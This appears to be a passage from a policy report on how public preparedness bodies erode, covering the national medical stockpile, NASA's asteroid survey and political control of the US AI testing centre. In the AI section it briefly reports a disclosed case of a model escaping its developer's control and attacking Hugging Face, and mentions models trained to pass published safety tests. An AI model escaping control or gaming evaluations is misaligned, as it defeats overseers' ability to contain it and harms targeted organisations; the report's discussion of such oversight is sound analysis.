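BARDA's successes added to the stockpile's costs. Once BARDA has paid to develop a new drug and buy the first supply, the stockpile usually has to store it and replace it when it expires. Of the $1.8 billion the stockpile needed for 2022, $672 million was for products that BARDA was handing over. Fixing the problems that had made the VaxGen contract fail led to more successful projects, but nobody had set aside enough money to store and replace the products.

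Still, spending less on anthrax would not necessarily have meant more masks. About a third of the $4.8 billion came from Project BioShield, which pays only for defences against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Officials were also willing to reduce the anthrax stock, and had proposed cutting its vaccine and antibiotics in 2015 to save money. Many other specialised drugs were below target too, and the policy of buying what the market did not supply would have put them ahead of masks. The biodefence purchases helped make the budget tight, and this policy made masks among the first things to be dropped.

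The audit the White House announced in March 2021 could have examined how much of this was due to Emergent's influence, but it does not seem to have produced a public report of its own. Congress had separately required GAO's review in a 2019 law, and members of Congress had asked for the inspector general's. GAO attributed the anthrax and smallpox spending to long-standing priorities, expiry dates and a lack of competition, and did not examine lobbying. The inspector general did not review how the head of ASPR made decisions.

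The National Academies also studied the interagency group in 2021, at ASPR's request, in *Ensuring an Effective Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise*. Their committee recommended that the group define its mission more clearly, revise its procedures and work more closely with outside partners. These changes would address poor management but would not by themselves pay for more supplies.

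### Was the stockpile ever meant for a pandemic?

ASPR officials told GAO that they had not designed the stockpile to supply the states during a long, nationwide emergency. Congress first funded it in 1998 to prepare for chemical and biological attacks. Some of its supplies are packed in containers that can reach any part of the country within 12 hours. This is useful if terrorists attack one city, but much less so if fifty states need masks for months. The stockpile was meant to supplement state and local supplies, but in 2020 most states had no stockpiles of their own. On this view, holding 1% of the masks needed for a severe pandemic was not neglect, because nobody had ever planned or paid for the stockpile to hold the rest.

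This explains well why the stockpile did not hold 3.5 billion masks, but it is a weaker excuse for not replacing the 85 million. The law has covered public health emergencies other than attacks since 2002. Officials added influenza drugs in 2003, wrote a plan for shipping pandemic supplies to every state, and carried out a huge deployment in 2009. By then, responding to a pandemic was plainly part of the job. But officials had not decided how large a part, and in 2023 the inspector general was still recommending that ASPR write a strategic plan to settle it.

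### The stockpile in 2026

HHS used Covid-19 relief money to refill the shelves. GAO gives these figures, in millions of items:

| Item | December 2019 | February 2022 | Target for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 | 626 | 300 |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 | 412 | 400 |
| Gloves | 16.9 | 4,300 | 4,500 |
| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8 | 79 | 265 |
| Ventilators | 0.019 | 0.158 | 0.168 |

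These stocks have probably changed a great deal since. In January 2022 the White House began giving 400 million of the N95s to the public, and most of the masks bought in 2020 and 2021 are now near or past their usual shelf life. As of 2022 the stockpile had no legal power to sell older masks to hospitals before they expired. The law doesn't require HHS to publish what it holds, so outsiders can't easily check whether it has replaced the older masks.

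ASPR still runs the stockpile, and its procedures have improved. The interagency group restarted in 2022, and its senior leaders now meet regularly, according to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026). GAO has closed all three of its 2022 recommendations as implemented. ASPR wrote new rules for the reviews in June 2024. The reviews it sent to Congress in 2023 and 2024 ranked the threats and showed what the budget could and could not cover.

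The HHS Office of Inspector General still listed all six of its recommendations as open in April 2026. They include writing the strategic plan, fully integrating the stockpile into ASPR and seeking a budget that matches its responsibilities. The list may be somewhat out of date, because one of the six is to restart the annual reviews, and GAO accepts that they have restarted.

The government has also returned to leaving ordinary supplies to others. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the stockpile gives priority to specialised products, many of which are hard to buy commercially. Following an executive order from March 2025, ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* encourages states, localities and tribes to store commercially available supplies such as protective equipment themselves, and ASPR offers them advice, planning tools and help with exercises.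 A bad decision in Washington would do less damage if all fifty states kept their own stockpiles, but when the Congressional Research Service examined the question in 2023, no federal law required them to. Governors also face elections, and voters may not reward them for preparedness any more than they reward presidents.

Plans for the stockpile can also change with each administration. In 2020 HHS planned to add 25 active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work, so that manufacturers could turn them into drugs during a shortage. The next administration cancelled the purchase. An executive order revived the idea in August 2025, and the first ingredients went into a new reserve at the end of that year, according to ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026).

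### What allowed the erosion

Because medical supplies expire, officials have to decide in each budget whether to replace them. Delaying replacement saves money immediately, so the stockpile can run down over ten years without anyone deciding to abandon it.

Few outsiders were likely to warn about the supply of masks. The stockpile's contents were partly secret, and hospitals saved money by keeping few masks on hand and ordering more as they needed them. Mask manufacturers did complain in 2009, but they had many other customers, so a stockpile order mattered much less to them than an anthrax vaccine order to Emergent. This gives specialised products an advantage over ordinary ones, regardless of how useful they are in a disaster.

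The stockpile's vague legal purpose made the shortage easier to overlook. Congress had told HHS to prepare for public health emergencies but had not said how many masks it needed or by when, so officials could hold 12 million without clearly breaking the law.

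## A legal deadline without the money: the asteroid survey

Congress set a much more exact task for NASA than for the stockpile. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By April 2025, NASA had found about 45% of these objects.

### An easy survey and a hard one

NASA started with the largest objects, those over one kilometre wide, which could do damage around the world. In 1992 it reported that these were the greatest hazard and that a survey could find most of them within a decade. The House science committee then pressed NASA to find 90% of them in ten years, and in 1998 NASA set up an office to coordinate the search. By 2014 NASA had found about 95%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). The search cost only about $4 million a year for most of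 the 2000s.

The second target came from the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005. An object 140 metres wide would strike with the energy of about 150 million tons of TNT, enough to devastate a region. NASA estimated that objects at least that wide hit Earth about once every 5,000 years, compared with once every million years for those over a kilometre.

The new law made the task much larger, but the programme's budget stayed at $4 million a year until 2009. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that NASA would miss the deadline because it lacked the money. The Council described two ways to finish by 2030. NASA could combine a space telescope with telescopes on the ground, which would be faster, or use large ground telescopes alone, which would be cheaper.

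Small asteroids are hard to find with visible-light telescopes, which detect only the sunlight that asteroids reflect. An asteroid 140 metres wide has about a fiftieth of the cross-sectional area of one a kilometre wide, so if their surfaces are similar it reflects about a fiftieth of the light. At the same distance from the Sun, it must be about seven times closer to Earth to look equally bright. If its surface is also darker and reflects only a fifth as much of the sunlight that hits it, it must be about 16 times closer. These telescopes can therefore detect many small asteroids only when the asteroids pass near Earth.

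Ground telescopes also can't see objects in the direction of the Sun, and they lose time to daylight and bad weather. In June 2020 an asteroid called 2020 LD, between 50 and 200 metres wide, passed closer to Earth than the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards.

### How long the rest would take

NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) gives the number of asteroids found and an estimate of how many remain. The totals and percentages below are calculated from those figures.

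| | Over 1 km | Over 140 m |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 874 | 11,373 |
| Estimated still to find | 50 | 14,000 |
| Estimated total | 924 | 25,373 |
| Share found | 95% | 45% |
| Further discoveries needed for 90% | none | about 11,460 |

The totals are uncertain because astronomers estimate them from the asteroids they count in part of the sky. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that NASA had located only about 40% of roughly 25,000 objects over 140 metres (The Washington Times, 2026).

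Telescopes found about 400 objects of this size in 2024. At that rate, NASA would need about 29 years to find another 11,460 and would reach 90% in 2054.

This is probably optimistic, because discoveries become rarer as fewer objects remain. If telescopes instead find the same share of the remaining objects each year, 400 out of 14,000 or about 2.9%, reaching 90% would take about 59 years. The record so far falls between these two assumptions. Telescopes found nearly 500 of these objects in 2014, when about 76% were still undiscovered. With 55% undiscovered, a constant share would give about 360 a year, somewhat fewer than the 400 they found.

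(The 76% comes from the inspector general's 2025 audit, which says NASA had found 24% by September 2014. The 2014 audit said 10%. The later figure is more plausible, because going from 10% to 45% by 2025 would have taken more than 800 discoveries a year.)

NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to speed this up. It will detect the heat that asteroids give off after sunlight warms them, so it can find dark ones that reflect little light. The telescope has to be in space because Earth's atmosphere blocks much of this infrared radiation. From there it can also search closer to the Sun. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025), from the news site SpacePolicyOnline, reports that the mission's lead scientist, Amy Mainzer, told a House hearing the telescope would allow NASA to reach 90% within 10 to 12 years. If it launches in late 2027, as Mainzer then planned,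 NASA would reach the target between 2037 and 2039. That would require about 880 to 1,050 discoveries a year, more than twice the present rate.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should also help. It will survey the southern sky for ten years. Although it isn't dedicated to asteroids, the European Space Agency (ESA) expects it to find tens of thousands of new ones, near Earth and elsewhere, according to Space Daily. Rubin opened in 2025, but worldwide discoveries of near-Earth objects have not yet risen. *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, reports 2,698 of all sizes found so far in 2026, a few hundred behind the previous year's pace.

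### One executive, then one civil servant

By 2014 the search budget had grown to $40 million a year, ten times its 2009 level, but NASA had not built an organisation to manage it. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that a single executive at headquarters, with no dedicated staff, ran a "loosely structured conglomerate of research activities". In fiscal year 2013 the executive oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards.

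The programme also had no overall plan with milestones and cost estimates. Its managers therefore couldn't tell the auditors what resources they needed or when they would meet the legal goal, which made it hard to argue for a bigger budget. Oversight of the money was weak too, because the executive both recommended who should receive awards and judged the recipients' work. The auditors found no fraud, but NASA had recently given $6.5 million over five years to a survey whose ability to find asteroids had declined steeply.

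NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, partly in response to the audit. Its achievements include signing agreements with four other federal agencies and writing procedures for warning the government about possible impacts. NASA first used the procedures in January 2025, when the asteroid 2024 YR4 briefly appeared to have more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes.

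The office itself remained tiny. In May 2025 it still had only one full-time civil servant, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). It also had help from a contractor and from several part-time staff, whose hours added up to about three full-time employees. In 2023 the office was responsible for a budget of $135.5 million.

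NASA knew about the problem. In July 2023 its policy office drafted a report on how the agency organised planetary defence, but NASA never released it because of expected resistance from senior managers. In March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing the policy office. The planetary defence office also reviewed itself in 2023 and asked for two new posts, including a deputy, and a more senior rank for its head. By January 2025 its superiors had not acted on these requests.

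Cooperation was patchy within NASA and outside it. Some NASA offices didn't know that the agency's 2023 planetary defence plan gave them tasks. NASA's agreements with three of the four outside agencies were not binding. NASA and the National Science Foundation, which supports many American observatories, had not planned well enough for maintaining the telescopes used in the search, which were over 21 years old on average. These telescopes will still matter after NEO Surveyor launches, because astronomers need repeated observations of a new object to work out whether it could hit Earth. The auditors expected the two new observatories to increase the number of objects detected tenfold, so there will be far more of this work.

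The search budget had also stopped growing. It was $41 million in fiscal year 2025, almost the same as in 2014, while consumer prices had risen by about a third. NASA accepted five of the audit's six recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to define a suitable structure for the office by March 2026 and to write a long-range plan by March 2027.

### The delays to NEO Surveyor

NEO Surveyor grew out of an earlier proposal called the Near-Earth Object Camera. By December 2020, the last month of the legal deadline year, it had spent more than five years in the first phase of design, and NASA was due to hold a review that month to decide whether it could move to the second. *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission* (Dreier, 2020) reports that NASA postponed the review, although its representatives had said publicly as recently as a week before it that they intended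 to proceed. NASA said it needed more time to assess the effect of Covid-19 on its planetary science budget and the mission's likely cost, and that the reasons were external to the project team.

The mission passed the review in May 2021. NASA then estimated its total cost at between $896 million and $991 million and planned to launch it in the first half of 2026.

The project needed about $170 million for the 2023 fiscal year. Bloomberg Government's *NASA Plans Cuts, Delay for Mission to Find Dangerous Asteroids* reports that the administration asked Congress for $39.9 million and proposed a two-year delay. Congress provided $90 million, about half of what the project needed. Mainzer warned that contractors and universities would have to cut or redirect jobs, and might not get the same experienced people back. A planning document from October 2022 put the increase in the mission's lifetime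 cost at $400 million. That was five times the roughly $80 million the government put off spending that year, though the cut caused only part of the increase.

In December 2022 NASA formally committed to building the telescope and launching it by June 2028. *Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Clears NASA Review, But Two-Year Delay Hikes Cost* (2022), also from SpacePolicyOnline, reports that the estimated development cost had risen from $500-600 million to $1.2 billion, not including launch. With launch and operations, the total was about $1.6 billion.

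Mainzer attributed the delay to cost overruns in other missions, which had led NASA to slow the project's funding. The inspector general likewise blamed unstable funding for the delays and cost growth. Some of the cost increase may reflect a more cautious estimate, since NASA said that its new commitments allowed for technical risks and uncertain budgets. But some of it came directly from the delay, since renegotiating contracts after the 2022 change of plan added $136 million.

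The mission has since kept to its revised budget and schedule, but with little room for error. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual assessment of the agency's major projects, found that NEO Surveyor had too little money in reserve and had moved $35 million forward from the 2026 fiscal year to cover 2025. Detector problems had used up spare time in the schedule. A new test chamber needed extra cleaning, and then some of its equipment didn't cool as expected, which could delay delivery of the instrument.

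The project had also found that it might need three observations of an object, instead of two, to track its orbit well enough. This could slow the survey because each asteroid would take up more telescope time. The project planned further tests by summer 2026 to find a solution. In October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade, part of the spacecraft's largest component, was ready.

### A mission with no industry behind it

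The asteroid survey is a case of erosion, because its purpose stayed the same while money and staff fell short. Congress reaffirmed that purpose in 2022, when it told NASA to launch the telescope by March 2026 "or the earliest practicable date".

Contractor dependence doesn't explain the delay either. NASA relies on a few specialised organisations to build NEO Surveyor, including its own Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and replacing one partway through would be difficult. But these organisations were waiting for money, not holding out for better terms, and their prices rose after NASA changed the schedule.

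There is little sign of capture, because no industry gained from leaving asteroids undiscovered. Money did go to other NASA missions instead, and companies worked on those missions too, but neither audit describes companies lobbying against the survey.

Scientists' preferences may have mattered more. NASA's science directorate mainly funds research that answers questions about the universe, and the survey is a practical service. The inspector general cites evidence that the scientific community valued such work less, which put it at a disadvantage in competing for funds. Planetary scientists set out their priorities for NASA every ten years, and planetary defence first appeared in the edition for 2023 to 2032. This resembles cultural capture, except that the outlook came from a profession rather than from companies seeking profit.

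The survey also lacked a company like Emergent to lobby for it year after year, and a mission without one can go underfunded even when everyone agrees it is worthwhile. NEO Surveyor's contractors wanted the work, but a telescope is a single sale, unlike a stockpile that the government has to keep replacing. Much of the public campaigning came from the Planetary Society, a non-profit that promotes space exploration.

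In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, a larger share than for any other activity in the survey. Members of both parties praised the work at the 2025 hearing. But voters rarely reward preparedness, so a legislator who let the telescope be delayed by two years had little reason to fear losing votes over it.

It is hard to prove that a strong industry would have prevented the delay, because companies' interests don't always protect a mission. GAO reports that Mars Sample Return, a much more expensive project that competed with planetary defence for money, is now closing down after the administration called it unaffordable. Still, the contrast with anthrax vaccine suggests that a persistent supplier can keep a programme funded year after year, whether or not it deserves the money.

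### Was it reasonable to go slowly?

NASA's defenders can argue that the first survey removed most of the danger, so the second could wait. Finding an asteroid usually reduces the known risk because its orbit turns out to be harmless. If it is on course to hit Earth, finding it early gives people time to deflect it or evacuate.

Suppose an impact by an object over a kilometre wide would kill a billion people, and an impact by a smaller one would kill 100,000 on average, since many of the smaller objects would land in the ocean or on empty land. At NASA's impact intervals, the large objects would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year and the smaller ones 20. Finding 95% of the large objects would cut the total from 1,020 deaths a year to 70. Raising the share of smaller objects found from 45% to 90% would save only another nine lives a year.

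The death tolls are invented, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of them. The delay also carries a small risk. Even if it leaves an extra half of the objects over 140 metres undiscovered from 2020 to 2039, the chance that one of those hits Earth in those 19 years is about 1 in 500. An official with a fixed budget could reasonably have put other dangers first.

This is a good argument for surveying the large objects first, but a weaker one for underfunding the second survey. In the same example, completing the second survey would save about 900 lives over a century. At $1.6 billion, that is about $1.8 million per life, and US regulators commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million. So the second survey could be worth its cost even though the first did far more good.

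The delay didn't save money either, because the telescope became more expensive in the meantime. The government kept the deadline, started the project and then cut its funding partway through. By Mainzer's account, that money covered overruns in other space missions, not protection against a greater danger. If the government had decided that the survey was less urgent, it could have asked Congress for a later deadline and funded a slower project steadily.

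### Why the deadline had so little force

The 2005 law set a target percentage and a deadline, but the money had to come from separate spending bills every year. The House science committee championed the survey, but the appropriations committees decided how much to spend on it. In November 2022 the science committee's chair asked for at least $140 million for NEO Surveyor, as Bloomberg Government reported, and the appropriations bills offered $80 million to $95 million. The survey had to compete for this money inside a directorate with other priorities, and had almost no full-time staff to argue for it.

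Each postponement also looked small. Delaying a launch by a year or two barely changes the chance of an impact in the meantime, and the extra cost falls on later budgets. An official under pressure this year therefore gains by postponing it, and the next official faces the same choice.

The exact target was still useful because auditors and legislators could show that NASA had missed it, which was harder to do for the stockpile's masks. In 2020 NASA's inspector general used the target to support a recommendation that the agency seek money to finish the survey, and NASA later committed to building NEO Surveyor. Congress now requires a progress report every year until NASA reaches the 90% target. But in 2025 the inspector general found that planned spending on planetary defence would fall sharply after the 2027 fiscal year, with no money for another spacecraft after NEO Surveyor.

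## Political control and changes of purpose at public AI safety bodies

NASA missed the deadline for its asteroid survey, but an Act of Congress still fixes the survey's purpose. No such law fixes the purpose of the US AI centre, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has since rewritten its mission and renamed it twice. In 2026 the centre lost two directors within three months, and officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

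### What the centre does and what it can spend

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards. Commerce announced it in November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. President Donald Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, but his administration kept the centre. Its duties now come from a statement by the Commerce Secretary and from the AI Action Plan, a July 2025 White House strategy whose recommendations don't bind agencies. A later secretary could change those duties by issuing another statement.

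The centre mainly tests whether AI models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. By spring 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so testers could measure a model's underlying abilities.

The centre also tests Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

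Published figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $15 million a year, depending on whether they include a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The loan was spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, adding about $5 million a year. The 2026 fiscal year ended in September 2026, so without new money the centre's budget falls by a third.

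A $15 million budget would pay for about 43 technical specialists and no computing, since IFP puts the full cost of each specialist at about $350,000 a year. IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a limited version of the work in the Action Plan and $84 million for all of it. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which suggests that it doesn't want to deprive the centre of money. Still, the centre's appropriations stayed flat for three years while companies released increasingly capable models, which is a mild case of erosion.

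### Three names and two missions

The centre has had three names, but its official mission has changed substantially only once. The 2023 mission comes from the Commerce Department's founding announcement, and the 2025 mission from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2025 statement. The current mission is on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

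| | November 2023 | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Main role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research | Same as 2025 |
| Risks to study | Emerging risks and the known effects of AI | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Same as 2025 |
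| Standards | Safety, security, testing and proof that content is AI-generated | Security, through voluntary standards | Same as 2025 |
| Work on other countries | Not a main task | Assess rivals' models, oppose burdensome foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards | Same as 2025 |

The 2025 change is a clear case of political redirection. Lutnick said that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He dropped the work on AI-generated content and the general aim of making AI safe from his statement of the body's role. He added the job of representing American interests abroad, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The body now has to defend companies from foreign regulators even though it is also supposed to find faults in their products.

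Part of the change is easy to defend. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are more likely to cause a catastrophe than mislabelled images, so a small office might well concentrate on them. The centre also kept much of its expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and continued testing models much as it had under Biden.

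The limit to "demonstrable" risks is harder to justify, because an agency for rare disasters has to prepare for risks that nobody has yet demonstrated. The wording may matter less now that some of these risks have occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, cited the attack as a reason to give the centre more money.

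The centre's third name followed a White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). NIST updated its general web page on AI the next day, and the page is now called *Super intelligence*. The centre's list of tasks is almost word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name is therefore much weaker evidence of a change of purpose than what officials did to the centre earlier in the year.

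### A director removed and reports withheld

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, and removed him four days into the job. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to the Washington Post, as cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, Burns was removed because the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

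The dispute with Anthropic is a more likely explanation than a background at an AI company, which didn't disqualify someone from a senior job at the centre. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had once led alignment work at OpenAI, and he kept his post. There can still be good reasons not to put a company's recent employee in charge of testing its products.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. During Fall's second month, the White House gave much of the government's most sensitive AI testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*,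 Federal Register, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

The order requires the three agencies to consult NIST but doesn't mention the centre. It also covers only cyberattacks, so it creates no new tests for biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that participation is voluntary, which leaves gaps if major developers decline, and that the order provides no new money.

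A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and he had also gained influence from the order. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

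The official reason for secrecy was concern that people could use new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report on how testers got a model to produce something dangerous could teach others to do the same. Developers could also train their models to pass a published test without making them any safer. These are good reasons to withhold methods and some results, but not everything. For example, the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reported weak safeguards without explaining how to exploit them.

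Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar argument in a letter to the White House dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers and American AI companies benefit from the findings, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

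The halt was never complete. The centre published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and later that month released a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. But Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna 2026) that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had specifically asked for research on this subject.

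Losing the reports on American models mattered more. In late 2024 the centre and UK AISI had published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The halt in publishing was supposed to last while the government implemented the June order, and the new classified tests were due by 1 August. But in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Secrecy also weakens fire-alarm oversight by Congress. If the centre doesn't publish its findings on an unreleased American model, the only outsider likely to know about them is the company that made the model, which has little reason to complain if officials ignore a bad result.

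### How much the tests counted: Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, three days after the report of the halt, the Commerce Department required a licence to publicly distribute two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) called this a significant new use of the law. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

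The centre's tests are meant to help decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the centre belongs to the department that made the decision. But according to Transformer, the centre was only marginally involved. It seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly briefed officials on the model's abilities.

People outside the centre mattered more. Transformer cites a Politico report naming seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, including Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of the seven was from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Business leaders and David Sacks, the White House's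 former AI adviser, also tried to influence the outcome. The centre had a similarly small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

This account relies heavily on unnamed officials, who may exaggerate their own importance or play down a rival's. Cabinet members also normally make decisions of this size, with a technical office only advising them. Because the centre's results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the officials ignored its advice or followed it. If the tests showed that Fable was dangerous, the ban might have been the right response, however messy the discussions were.

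Still, nobody was required to wait for the tests or to explain a decision that went against the results. The Food and Drug Administration had the power to stop VaxGen's human trial, whereas the centre can only give advice, so its influence depends on who is willing to listen.

Transformer adds that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre's tests may have been less thorough, which would be unsurprising given its budget, or it may have reported its findings privately.

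### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had forced him out, but Morris reported in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that Commerce gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre while still running the rest of NIST. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed the arrangement to the Daily Signal (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't done so by early November.

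Meanwhile, the White House set up new bodies to deal with AI. When it introduced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, the centre was not on the list of participating agencies. On 4 October, days after AI companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and its other three members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology research and the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The four report to Trump and Wiles, and none of them comes from Commerce.

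The Force had no budget or legal authority when Trump announced it (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It may matter little, and a later president could abolish it as easily as Trump created it. But it gave the White House another group to consult about AI, and the centre had no seat on it.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two anonymous former government officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

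The centre was never legally independent. Its director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the President. The White House could always give the centre orders through that chain, and had already removed a director and stopped publications before November. The new danger is informal requests, which leave few records. If a White House adviser phones to ask for a softer conclusion, an inspector general may never find out, and the staff may not know whether they are allowed to refuse.

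But others told the Associated Press that closer contact with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre had little influence over the Mythos decision, partly because it was several levels below the people making the decision. Senior stockpile officials saw similar benefits in their move to ASPR. In July Kratsios told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", so it has at least one supporter close to the President. But the centre could lose any influence it gains this way when the President or his advisers change, and until then it has to stay on good terms with them.

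### The British institute

UK AISI shows that a safety body can be close to political leaders and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. According to Transformer, the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and seems to have more influence across government than its American counterpart.

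The British institute also has much more money than the American centre, and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts the centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the centre's funding, counting the loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget.

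In February 2025, four months before the American change, the British government changed the focus of its AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study how criminals use AI.

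Both governments replaced the word "safety" in their AI safety bodies' names and narrowed the bodies' missions within a few months of each other. But the British institute still publishes research and test results, and AI companies still include its findings in their documents. This suggests that the renaming did limited damage, and that the instability at the American centre came from later decisions about its leaders and reports.

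The British institute has no better legal protection, however. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No law establishes it, and it has no direct power to regulate. A future minister could rename it again or stop its reports. British ministers may also find bad news about AI models easier to tolerate because most of the leading developers are American. The American centre tests companies that the President wants to win a race against China, so its findings are more likely to embarrass someone powerful.

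### What legal protections would change

Obernolte has sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that would write the centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

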